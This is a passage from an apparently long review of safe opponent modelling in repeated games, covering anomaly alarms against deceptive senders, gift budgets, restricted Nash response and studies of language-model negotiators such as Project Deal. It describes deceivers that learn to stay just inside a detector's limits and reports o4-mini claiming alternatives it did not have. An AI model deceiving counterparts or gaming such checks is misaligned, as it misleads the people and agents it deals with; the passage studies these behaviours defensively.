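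1. It checks whether the sender's moves so far are typical of that type.
2. It checks whether its own total reward is within the range it would expect against that type.
3. It permanently removes any type that fails either check, on the assumption that opponents don't change type during a game.
4. If at least one type is left, it plays as before. If none is left, it switches to a fallback strategy.

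The first check has two versions. The simpler one compares how often the sender has made each move with how often that type would make it. The type fails if any frequency differs from the expected one by more than a proportion δ. This works only if the type chooses its moves independently each round, and δ must be large in short games. Over 12 rounds, a random sender makes each of the 11 offers about 1.09 times on average. If δ were 0.3, every possible sequence would fail, because each offer would have to appear exactly once and that would fill only 11 rounds. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ change with the length of the game.

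The other version handles types whose moves depend on what happened earlier. The receiver simulates many sequences of moves by such a type, then compresses each one, along with the real sequence, using gzip, a common file-compression program. With δ at 0.1, the type fails if the real sequence compresses better or worse than the middle 80% of the simulated ones. If a sender keeps repeating a low offer, the random type fails because repetition compresses unusually well.

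The reward check works similarly. The receiver simulates its total reward against each type and checks whether its actual total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles. If the receiver accepts every offer and ω is 0.3, a sender posing as random would have to leave it at least 5.4 units over the 12 rounds. A real random sender leaves it 6 on average, while an unchecked deceiver leaves it between 1.8 and 3.6 at the rates above.

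### What to do when no type fits

In zero-sum games, the fallback is the minimax strategy, another name for the secure strategy. Alon and colleagues test it in a 12-round game with two possible payoff tables. One table is chosen at random at the start, and only the row player knows which. The numbers below are the row player's payoffs, and the column player's are the same numbers with the signs reversed. Neither player sees its payoffs until the end.

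| | Column plays Left | Column plays Middle | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, Row plays Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, Row plays Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, Row plays Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, Row plays Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player usually plays Top in Game 1 and Bottom in Game 2. A level 0 column player therefore takes Top as a sign of Game 1 and answers with Middle, for a payoff of 0. A level 1 row player exploits this by playing Bottom in Game 1. The level 0 column player then concludes that it is in Game 2, plays Left and loses 4 a round. But a level 2 column player anticipates this, plays Right and wins 2 a round.

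The row player now faces an opponent it can't model. It expected Left and keeps seeing Right. The reward check is useless because the payoffs are hidden, but the frequency check rules out every column player on its list. It falls back on Top, which guarantees at least 0 in Game 1. The column player's best response is Middle, so both get 0 from then on. If the alarm were false, the row player would lose very little, only the chance to keep deceiving a weaker opponent.

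The receiver loses much more reward by using the fallback in the ultimatum game. Once the alarm goes off, the receiver refuses every offer for the rest of the game, so both sides get nothing. A receiver that was getting 0.15 a round from a deceiver loses that too. Refusal is worthwhile only if the receiver has something better to do, or if the sender foresees it and makes better offers to avoid it.

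### How well the alarm works

Alon and colleagues ran the ultimatum game with five values of δ and five of ω, for 25 combinations. They report 50 runs per combination in the text but 20 in a figure caption. According to their algorithm, raising either setting makes the checks stricter, although a few passages in the paper describe the opposite effect.

Against a truly random sender, a receiver with strict settings often decided that the sender wasn't random and refused everything, which lost the receiver money and had no effect on the sender. This is to be expected when the accepted range is so narrow. When ω is 0.3, the range covers only about the middle 40% of simulated totals. If the receiver accepts every offer, a random sender has only about a 1% chance of staying within that range in all 12 rounds. Unlike the betting test in the previous section, the ℵ-mechanism doesn't limit false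 alarms over a whole game.

The deceiver with the 0.1 threshold still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and make more of them generous. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But the receiver's own reward stayed roughly the same as without the mechanism in some settings, and fell by more than half in others.

The deceiver with the 0.5 threshold took part only when the settings were loose, because otherwise the offers it needed to make to avoid the alarm weren't worth making. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence. The outcome is more equal, but a receiver with no other offers would have been better off deceived.

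The right settings depend on whom the receiver expects to meet. Suppose that under strict settings a deceiver leaves the receiver 5.4 units instead of 3.6, but false alarms cut what the receiver gets from a random sender from 6 units to 3. The receiver gains 1.8 units from each deceiver and loses 3 from each random sender. Strict settings are then worthwhile only if fewer than 37.5% of the senders are random.

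### A deceiver that knows about the alarm

The deceivers in these simulations know exactly how the mechanism works and can predict when it will raise an alarm. They mix in enough different offers to pass the compression check, keep the receiver's total inside the accepted range, and take whatever is left. When a deceiver would lose more than it gains by passing the checks, it lets the alarm sound. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism gives the deceiver a reason to learn a new trick and doesn't make it reveal its type. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

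The checks are still useful because they limit how much the deceiver can take without setting them off. The limit gets weaker towards the end of the game, when the sender has very little to lose from a refusal of all further offers. An agent might do better by drawing its settings at random and keeping them private, so that the deceiver has to leave a wider margin. The simulations don't cover that case.

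An alarm means only that the opponent's behavior doesn't fit any type on the agent's list. The opponent may have made a random slip, or the agent may have misjudged how an ordinary opponent behaves. A simpler opponent can also trigger the alarm, because an agent at level k models only level k − 1, not lower levels. An unusually generous opponent can too, because the reward check also flags totals that are too high. Alon and colleagues suggest adding the lower levels to the list and replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score for how well each type fits. They also suggest that an oversensitive alarm could produce something like paranoia in people, without elaborate reasoning about others' motives.

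Which of these explanations is right matters little to the decision to stay or leave. Once no model fits the opponent, the agent has no good reason to expect more than its security value, and it should compare that value with its outside option.

### Losing to a better bargainer

An agent can also do badly against an opponent that isn't hiding anything. The agent may ask for too little, concede too early or accept the first reasonable offer. If its predictions about the opponent are all correct, an anomaly check will find nothing. A deceived agent, by contrast, acts on a false belief that the opponent gave it. Most of the evidence on unequally matched language models concerns weak bargaining, not deception.

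Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a good example because people traded real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend, and the agents negotiated with each other on Slack without checking back with the employees.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants learned of this difference only after completing a survey. The 186 deals from one of the all-Opus markets, worth just over $4,000, were the only ones carried out.

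Anthropic estimated the effect of the model by comparing prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

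The participants didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance.

The loss would have been hard to spot from a few deals. In the real market, the average participant made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At the estimated price gaps, using Haiku for the same deals would have cost that participant about $14 in total, spread over items of very different value.

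In some cases Opus simply asked for more than Haiku did. It listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it, while Haiku listed the ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Nothing in the results suggests that Opus deceived Haiku or modelled it especially well, so an owner in this position needs a second opinion on prices more than a test for deception. A worse price also doesn't always mean that the owner should have stayed out. If the bike's owner would have accepted $30, selling it for $38 was still better than keeping it.

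### When the stronger model doesn't win

Weaker agents have also got worse deals in simulated markets. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, got 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to itself, and GPT-3.5 got the least (14.13% less). Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more.

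These percentages are of the sale price, so the percentage effect on a seller's profit can be much larger. If an item costs the seller 80 and would normally sell for 100, a price cut of 14.13% removes about 70% of the profit.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps between newer models. In a multi-round ultimatum game, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a lopsided 83.35 when it made the first proposal to GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini also did worst in a buying and selling game, although general benchmarks rate it close to the full GPT-4.1. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will bargain.

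*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) presents the most detailed comparison, based on 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The buyer and seller have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both get nothing if they fail.

Among one company's models, the stronger model did better as both seller and buyer. GPT-5.2 gave up only 35.2% of the gains when it sold to GPT-5-mini, but took 52.3% when it bought from it. As a seller, it held out an average of 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did.

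This pattern didn't hold across companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the gains when selling to flagship models from OpenAI and Google, even though it is a flagship model itself. When it bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91.4% of the gains. Qwen3-Max seems to concede a lot as a seller, whoever is buying, and an opponent could learn this from its record without modeling its reasoning in depth. Liang and Xu point out that Project Deal, which used only Claude models, may give the impression that upgrading an agent reliably gets better terms.

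They also found that the instructions mattered more than the model. The prompts told both agents how much each side would lose from delay, and buyers got a much larger share when the seller stood to lose more. An owner whose agent does badly may therefore be able to fix the problem by changing the prompt, without replacing the agent or leaving the market.

### Where weakness becomes exploitation

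A weak bargainer becomes easier to exploit when it reveals what it is willing to pay. Zhu and colleagues told buyers not to disclose their budgets unless necessary, but many did so when a seller asked early in the conversation. The seller then based its offers on that figure, sometimes going above the list price, and the buyer accepted. The seller's model of the buyer was very shallow, and the buyer had supplied it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "information asymmetry exploitation", defined as using knowledge of a counterpart's constraints to anchor offers and extract as much as possible.

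Predictable opening offers may create another weakness. Ríos and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet bargain against copies of themselves, with the seller's cost varying between 20 and 40. Sellers often opened at 50 or another round number whatever their cost, and the opening offer largely determined the final price, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for Gemini and 0.78 for Claude. Ríos and colleagues say this regularity could be exploitable, though they didn't train an opponent to exploit it. But a seller that always opens at 50 reveals less about its cost than one that opens higher when its cost is higher.

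None of these studies shows a language model planting a belief early in the game and profiting from it later, as Alon and colleagues' sender does. The closest case in this literature is the small model that Piche and colleagues trained, which lied about the rules of rock-paper-scissors to get a larger share of the coins. Language models can probably learn longer deceptions with enough training, but ordinary negotiations between off-the-shelf models are weak evidence of how often they deceive this way.

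### Accepting deals that are worse than no deal

Weaker models also accept deals that leave them worse off than walking away, even when nobody is trying to trick them. In 2,160 of Liang and Xu's negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself, and the prompt told both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money. The weakest group of models still agreed to a contract with an expected loss for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0% for flagships.

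Two models accounted for most of these contracts, GPT-4o-mini at 36.2% and Qwen2.5-14B at 20%. Neither reasons step by step before answering, which the other seven models can do. In 79% of the bad contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. In the rest, the seller agreed to less than its costs. Both sides ran on the same model, so no stronger opponent was needed to produce these contracts. The cause looks like poor arithmetic or a failure to follow instructions.

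Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of error between different models. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget as a buyer in 11.76% of cases and sold below cost in 7.91%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 1.69% and 0.5%. These models are now old, and Liang and Xu's results for flagship models suggest that newer ones rarely make such mistakes in simple contracts.

An owner can prevent most of these losses with a program that blocks any proposed deal worth less than the outside option. Liang and Xu recommend a check of this kind for weaker models. The check doesn't need to model the opponent, so an opponent with deeper reasoning gains nothing from modelling the check. But it does need a reliable figure for what the deal is worth. If the agent bases that figure on what the opponent said, the opponent can still deceive the agent.

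### Neglecting the alternative

A bargainer should hold out for better terms when it has a good alternative and settle more readily when it doesn't. Language models often fail to make this adjustment. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), Shah, Agarwal and colleagues had four smaller OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house against copies of themselves. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Human negotiators with the same limits typically settled at $230,000.

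Shah and colleagues then created six scenarios by changing how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal. When the models also had details about the house and the local market, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six. The reasoning model o4-mini changed its price, but not sensibly. Its median was $235,000, the most the buyer could pay, when the buyer had other houses to choose from and was in no hurry. It was the same when a recession had left the seller desperate to sell.

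The prompts described the alternatives in words and kept the price limits the same in every scenario, so the models had no exact figure for the value of walking away and might do better with one. In the original negotiations, o4-mini also claimed to have alternatives it didn't have in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for humans. This is deception, though the study doesn't show that it got the model better terms.

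Some agents keep negotiating after the other side has stated its final position. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker buyers with low budgets often kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the negotiation hit its 30-round limit. These buyers lost only time, but an agent that pays for each round would also lose money. Its owner should set the walk-away price and the maximum number of rounds in advance, and enforce both outside the model.

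## Keep playing with a limit on what you can lose

An agent that thinks it has found a weakness in its opponent can set a floor for its expected total payoff and exploit the weakness only as far as the floor allows. A strategy is safe if its expected total never falls below the floor, whatever the opponent does. Over T rounds of a game with security value v, the usual floor is Tv, which the agent could secure without modelling its opponent.

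### How an opponent teaches a false lesson

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for 1 unit a round and starts by choosing each move with equal probability. The opponent plays rock 100 times in a row, so the agent switches to always playing paper. The opponent then switches to scissors and wins every round until the agent notices. If that takes 20 rounds, the agent loses 20 units. The opponent could expect to break even while playing rock, because every move breaks even on average against an agent that chooses evenly at random.

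Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) call this the "get-taught-and-exploited problem" in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*. A better model doesn't remove it, since the opponent may be modelling the agent too. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) therefore restrict how the agent uses its model instead of changing the model. They call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the security value. In a two-player zero-sum game, that means its exploitability is at most ε.

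### Why winnings are the wrong budget

An agent can be unsafe even if it risks only what it has already won. Ganzfried and Sandholm consider an agent that is $50 ahead after 50 of 100 rounds, in a game whose value is 0. For the remaining 50 rounds, it plays strategies that can lose at most $1 a round on average. Its expected losses can't exceed the $50 it has won, but it may have won that money by luck from an opponent that made no mistakes.

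Two rounds of matching pennies show the problem. The agent tosses a fair coin in the first round. If it wins, it risks the 1 unit it won by always showing heads in the second round, because it thinks the opponent favours tails. If it loses, it tosses the coin again. An opponent that foresees this plan always wins the second round after the agent wins the first. The agent then ends with 0 if it won the first round and averages −1 if it lost, so its expected total is −0.5. The total is negative because the agent's first-round wins no longer offset its first-round losses.

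*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows that an agent can leave equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee itself the value of the game, if it risks only what the opponent's mistakes have given it in expectation. This disproved Ganzfried and Sandholm's 2011 conclusion that no agent could do both.

### Risk only what the opponent has given away

A gift is the amount by which an opponent's move raises the agent's expected payoff above the value of the game. To calculate it, the agent averages over its own random choices, so the luck of the draw doesn't count. If k is the budget, σ the mix the agent played and a the move the opponent made, the new budget is

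k + u(σ, a) − v.

The budget starts at 0, and the agent may use any mix whose exploitability is at most k.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, Pass, which pays the agent 0.1 whatever the agent plays. The value of the game is still 0, because the opponent never has to pass. The agent suspects that this opponent plays rock whenever it doesn't pass. With a budget k of up to one third, the agent's best safe response is to move a probability of k from scissors to paper. On average, it then gains 2k against rock and loses k against paper or scissors.

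| Round | Budget before | Agent's chances of rock, paper, scissors | Opponent plays | Agent's expected result | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | Pass | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 33%, 43%, 23% | Rock | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 33%, 63%, 3% | Rock | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5%, 95%, 0% | Scissors | −0.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | | | |

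In round 1, the agent might have drawn paper and won 1 unit, but its budget would still have been 0. In round 5, the opponent switches to scissors to exploit the agent's lean toward paper. The opponent wins back only the 0.9 it had given away, and the agent returns to the even mix. If the agent had always played paper from round 3 on, it would have gained a total of 2 in rounds 3 and 4, but then lost 1 a round until it noticed the switch.

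Adding up the updates over T rounds gives a budget equal to the agent's expected total minus Tv. The agent never risks more than it has in the budget, so the budget can't go below 0 and the expected total can't go below Tv. This guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the whole procedure, as long as it can't predict the agent's random draws.

In plain rock-paper-scissors, the opponent cannot give gifts. The agent's only secure strategy is the even mix, and every move earns the opponent exactly 0 against it, so even an opponent that has played rock a thousand times has given no gift. If the agent then favoured paper, an opponent that had planned for this could win that round on average and break even in all the others. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) shows that, in general, an opponent's strategy can give gifts only if the agent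 has at least one equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response.

Gifts are harder to count in poker, because the agent sees how the opponent played one hand but not how it would have played the others. The procedure assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible in everything the agent didn't see. This undercounts the gifts, so the limit on losses still holds.

The floor applies to the expected total, so an agent that can't withstand a run of bad luck also needs a limit on its actual losses.

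### Starting with an allowance

An agent can also start with a budget of L instead of 0. Its expected total is then at least Tv − L, and it can exploit opponents even in a game without gifts.

In plain rock-paper-scissors, a very small allowance can be enough. Suppose L is 0.01 and the opponent always plays rock. If the agent risks its whole budget each round, the budget triples each time, from 0.01 to 0.03, 0.09, 0.27 and 0.81. After five rounds, the budget is large enough for the agent to play only paper. But if the opponent had played paper or scissors even once during those rounds, the agent would have lost its whole budget. Against an opponent that plays rock only half the time, the agent has about a 3% chance of getting through all five rounds with its budget intact.

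The agent does better if it risks only part of its budget each round, as with the betting capital in the earlier test for exploitation. Against this opponent, the best share to risk is a quarter. The budget then grows by half when the opponent plays rock and shrinks by a quarter when it plays anything else. Growing from 0.01 to 1 takes about 78 rounds on average.

McCracken and Bowling's method adds β/t to the agent's loss budget in round t, where β is the most a strategy can lose in one round relative to the security value. In rock-paper-scissors, β is 1, so the additions total about 7.5 units over 1,000 rounds and 9.8 over 10,000. The agent's expected total loss can't exceed these amounts, so its worst-case expected loss per round shrinks towards zero as play continues.

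The method was tested on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which played 1,000 games against every other entrant in 50 tournaments. With the limit added, 15 programs scored significantly higher. Four scored lower, but not significantly. Five programs had negative totals without the limit, but all 24 had positive totals with it. The weaker programs gained most, because they most often met opponents they couldn't model.

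None of these methods comes with a proof of how much the agent will win from a weak opponent. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) provide one for a method that mixes the secure strategy with a no-regret rule. In each round, the agent follows the no-regret rule with probability α and its secure strategy otherwise. It starts with a tiny α and doubles it each time the secure strategy has done clearly worse than some alternative. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's expected total is at most 1 below what the secure strategy would have earned. Its external regret grows only about as fast as the square root of T. The agent needs to see only its own payoffs, but its secure strategy must use every action with some minimum probability.

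In rock-paper-scissors, this limits the expected loss to 2 units, however long the match lasts, but the agent exploits weak opponents very slowly. With the settings in the paper, it would win only about 100 of the 10,000 units available from an opponent that plays rock for 10,000 rounds. EXP3, the bandit version of Hedge, would win at least 9,000, but could lose about 950 to a strong opponent. In a match of a million rounds, the safer method would take about 230,000 rounds to exploit the opponent fully. The proof that the safer method exploits weak play covers only opponents whose moves don't react to the agent's.

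### Assume that the model may be wrong

A budget limits how much the agent risks, but the agent also needs a strategy that gains as much as possible for that risk. Restricted Nash response, which Michael Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007, finds one by solving a modified game in which the opponent must follow the agent's model of it with probability p. Otherwise, the opponent is free to try to beat the agent. At p = 0 the agent plays its equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it plays a best response to the model.

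Suppose the agent in matching pennies predicts that its opponent will show heads 60% of the time. Always showing tails earns 0.2 a round if the prediction is right and loses 1 a round if the opponent is free to respond. In the modified game it earns an average of 0.2p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 5/6. If p is lower, the agent should keep tossing its coin. Showing tails more than half the time, but not always, reduces the gain and the loss by the same proportion, so it never beats both always showing tails and tossing the coin.

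In zero-sum games, no strategy with the same exploitability can earn more against the model than a restricted Nash response, because it would then also score higher in the modified game. The trade-off is much better in some games than in matching pennies. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports a case in Leduc hold'em where a response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the gain from a full best response with only 6% of its exploitability.

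*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that no such bargain exists in matching pennies. Suppose the agent is told which side the opponent will show. It acts on this with probability λ and otherwise tosses a fair coin. If the information is right, it earns λ a round on average, which is 1 − λ less than it could have earned. If the information is wrong, it loses λ a round on average, which is 1 + λ less than it could have earned. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, and any strategy that reduces the first to 1 − λ has a second of at least 1 + λ.

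*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) objects that restricted Nash response is too cautious. If the agent is fairly confident in its model, it should evaluate its strategy against opponents that differ slightly from the model, rather than against a perfect counter-strategy. This is reasonable when the model's errors come from a small sample, but much less so against a predictor, which may have deliberately produced a misleading sample.

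Outside zero-sum games, an opponent pursuing its own payoff may not minimize the agent's. Ganzfried (2022) proposes a "safe equilibrium" in which opponents act rationally with a set probability and may do anything otherwise. Such an equilibrium always exists, but computing one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, give the agent separate settings for its confidence in the prediction and the amount of risk it will tolerate. An agent facing a predictor should keep these settings separate, because confidence in a prediction doesn't make a large loss more tolerable.

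### Raise the risk as evidence accumulates

Li and Huang's method increases p during the match. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in broad groups of situations. It assumes a weakness only when the confidence interval for an action's frequency lies more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. The interval remains valid under repeated checking. The agent then models the opponent using the end of the interval closest to equilibrium, which is the smallest deviation that fits the evidence.

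The agent recalculates its response six times in an 800-hand match, using a variant of restricted Nash response that applies p at each decision. Before playing a new strategy, it calculates that strategy's exact exploitability. If this is above a set budget, the agent discards the strategy and keeps or lowers its current p. A bad model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't push the expected loss per hand above the budget, even if the opponent knows the agent's full strategy and adapts to it.

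Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, the method eventually gained 6.2 times as much per hand as a rule that fully exploited a weakness only after winnings had confirmed it. Twelve of the opponents made small mistakes across many decisions, and the rule never fully exploited any of them.

Li and Huang also tried mixing the equilibrium strategy with a best response, using the same model and the same p. That mixture was exploitable for 2.04 chips a hand, although the budget was 0.15. A full best response is so exploitable that mixing in even part of it exceeds the limit. A restricted response avoids this because it is built to withstand an opponent free to choose its own strategy. But the exact check is practical only in games small enough to search completely.

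Unlike a gift budget, a limit per hand also allows losses to add up. An opponent that misled the agent in the first 40 hands could win up to 0.15 chips in each of the remaining 760, or 114 chips in all. If the agent must not lose more than 30 chips, it should return to its equilibrium strategy after risking the full 0.15 in 200 hands, unless gains from the opponent's mistakes have made up for some of the losses.

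### Learning from hands the opponent hides

To exploit an opponent, an agent needs a model of how it plays, and in poker some of the evidence stays hidden. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand and folds 40% of the time when the agent bets. It might fold 60% of its weak hands and 20% of its strong ones, or 20% of its weak hands and 60% of its strong ones. In the first case, two thirds of the hands that call are strong. In the second, two thirds are weak, so the agent can profitably bet with more of its middling hands. If the agent usually gives up after a call, it rarely sees the opponent's cards and can't tell which kind of opponent it faces.

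*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) shows that estimates based only on revealed hands converge to the wrong frequencies, so playing more hands doesn't solve this problem. In the simplest case, a fold always hides the cards and a call always reveals them, so an agent that counts only revealed hands would conclude that the opponent never folds.

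The agent can instead probe by playing on until both sides show their cards. Suppose it finds that the opponent calls with a weak hand in 20% of all deals. Weak hands make up 50% of deals, so the agent can infer, without seeing any folded hands, that the opponent folds a weak hand in the other 30% of deals, which is 60% of its weak hands.

An opponent can exploit probing, so Guo allows only probes whose worst-case payoff is at most a chosen amount below the agent's guaranteed payoff. This floor holds however the agent chooses its probes and however the opponent adapts. "Safe observation capacity" is the highest rate at which a probe within the limit can reach the decision the agent wants to observe, leaving out the opponent's effect on how often that decision comes up. Under Guo's conditions, the number of hands needed is roughly inversely proportional to this capacity. Halving the margin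 of error takes about four times as many hands.

The agent can reach some decisions only by risking a loss. For these, the capacity at first grows in proportion to the loss the agent permits, so halving that loss doubles the wait. In one test with a million hands, the opponent folded too often on the last betting round. Guo could certify a gain of 0.485 against it by watching public actions alone, and 0.692 with safe probing.

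The estimates assume the opponent doesn't change its play. A predictor that recognizes a probe could show the agent misleading hands, and the floor would then limit only what the agent loses by believing them.

### When the agent has only an approximate equilibrium

Gift budgets normally require an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for large games. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's existing fixed strategy. The agent may then risk any amount by which its expected total exceeds this lower baseline. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) uses a similar standard called "adaptation safety", under which adapting should not make an agent more exploitable than its starting strategy.

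Jeary and Turrini tested this in a version of Kuhn poker with six cards, where each player antes £1, gets one card and can bet another £1. One opponent played at random throughout. Another played at random for 100 hands and then used a best response for 900, much like a teacher that starts to exploit what it has taught. The table shows average results in pounds per hand for an agent that always acts first, which is a disadvantage. One of its two starting strategies came from the full game and the other from a cruder three-card version.

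| Starting strategy | Floor | Random opponent, no exploitation | Random opponent, safe exploitation | Switching opponent, no exploitation | Switching opponent, safe exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | −0.061 | 0.141 | 0.270 | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| Three-card version | −0.098 | 0.036 | 0.481 | −0.085 | −0.047 |

Safe exploitation helped even against the switching opponent, saving the agent about £6 over 1,000 hands with the better starting strategy and £37 with the cruder one. But that opponent misled the agent by playing randomly, which gives away a lot in 100 hands. A predictor would look for a way to mislead the agent that loses less, which would leave the agent with less to risk and less to gain.

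The cruder strategy won more from the random opponent partly because its lower floor allowed more risk. Even an opponent that makes no mistakes can add to this budget by failing to exploit the agent as much as it could, so the agent should not treat the whole budget as evidence that its opponent is weak.

The timing of exploitation also matters. The results in the table come from a rule that risks the available budget in every hand. With the better starting strategy against the random opponent, waiting until the budget covered a full best response won less, at 0.202 a hand, and saving exploitation for the end of the match won only 0.172.

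### Use the outside option as the floor

An agent that can sit out individual rounds can use its outside option to set a floor on its total reward. Researchers study such problems as conservative bandits, in which one option is a known baseline and the agent's total reward must never fall below a set share of what it would have earned by choosing the baseline every round.

Suppose sitting out pays 1 a round, playing pays between 0 and 2, and the agent sets a floor on its total earnings at 90% of what it would have earned by always sitting out. Each round it sits out moves its total 0.1 further above the floor, and each round of play that pays 0 moves it 0.9 closer. The agent can therefore play once after sitting out nine rounds, and once every ten rounds after that if the game keeps paying 0. If a round of play pays 2, the agent's total moves 1.1 further above the floor, and it can play again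 immediately.

The agent can safely risk its actual winnings here because sitting out gives a guaranteed payoff. Its total stays above the floor in every possible run, so its average does too. The matching pennies agent had no guaranteed payoff, and it fell below its floor whenever it lost the first round.

In the standard problem, each option's payoffs vary randomly around a fixed average. After enough trials, the agent can predict roughly what the game will pay and keep less in reserve. If the opponent adapts, past payoffs are little help in predicting the next one, so the agent must always keep enough in reserve to cover a payoff of 0. If the opponent pays 2 for a hundred rounds and then nothing, the agent will still stop playing before it falls below 90% of its outside option. However, any conclusion it drew from those rounds about how good the game is may be wrong.

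The agent can't replace the 10% with a small fixed allowance and still be sure of learning whether the game is worth playing. Müller and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Lattimore that an agent seeing only its own payoffs can't both keep its expected loss relative to one fixed action below a constant and have vanishing regret against every other action. Their method avoids this limit because an even mix of rock, paper and scissors keeps trying every move, whereas an agent that sits out learns nothing about the game.

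If the security value is above the outside option, the agent can secure a surplus each round and put it at risk. An agent that gets 0.05 a round for playing rock-paper-scissors, and would get 0 elsewhere, could secure 5 units over 100 rounds. If it only needs to do as well as it would by leaving, it can risk those 5 units to test a suspected weakness, even though the opponent has given it no gifts.

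If the security value is below the outside option, the agent can still set aside an allowance to find out whether this opponent is weak. In matching pennies with a fee of 0.05 a round, an allowance of 5 units covers 100 rounds if the agent picks its moves with a fair coin, or fewer if it also bets some of the allowance on its model of the opponent.

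## Leave the game when leaving can itself be predicted

Before each round of a repeated game, an agent that can quit has to compare leaving now with its best plan for staying. That plan might be to play the secure strategy to the end, or to play one more round, learn from it and decide again. If n rounds remain and the outside option is worth w per round, the agent should leave when its best plan for staying has an expected total payoff below nw. It should use past losses only to predict how it will do in the remaining rounds.

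As before, an agent whose security value is at least w doesn't have to leave. The decision is harder when the security value is below w.

### One more round as a test

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Ten rounds remain, and leaving is worth 2 a round, or 20 in total. The opponent either cooperates for as long as the agent does or always defects. The agent plans to cooperate and to leave after the opponent's first defection.

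With a cooperative opponent, the agent earns 30. With a constant defector, it earns 0 in the first round, then leaves and earns 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 18. Not playing at all earns 20, so playing gains 10 or loses 2, and the agent should play if it thinks the chance that the opponent is cooperative is above 2/12, or about 17%. If it couldn't leave later, it would earn only 9 from the constant defector, and that chance would have to be above 52%.

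Suppose the agent puts the probability at 30%. The next round is then worth only 0.9 on average, less than the 2 it would get by leaving. But that round also reveals which opponent it faces. With ten rounds left, playing and then using that information to decide whether to stay is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 18 = 21.6, more than the 20 from leaving now, so the agent should play. With only four rounds left, it would need a probability above 33%, so it should leave. In the last round, when the information has no further use, it would need 67%.

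A predictor could pose as cooperative and defect later. If it first defects in round k, the agent ends up with 17 + k, which is at least 18 and is below 20 only if the predictor defects in the first two rounds.

### How a stronger opponent can extort

An opponent that gains from the game needs the agent to keep playing. In a zero-sum game, the opponent gains only what the agent loses, so an agent that can leave without penalty can avoid the loss by doing so. In a general-sum game, the opponent can give the agent just enough to make it stay, while keeping the rest for itself.

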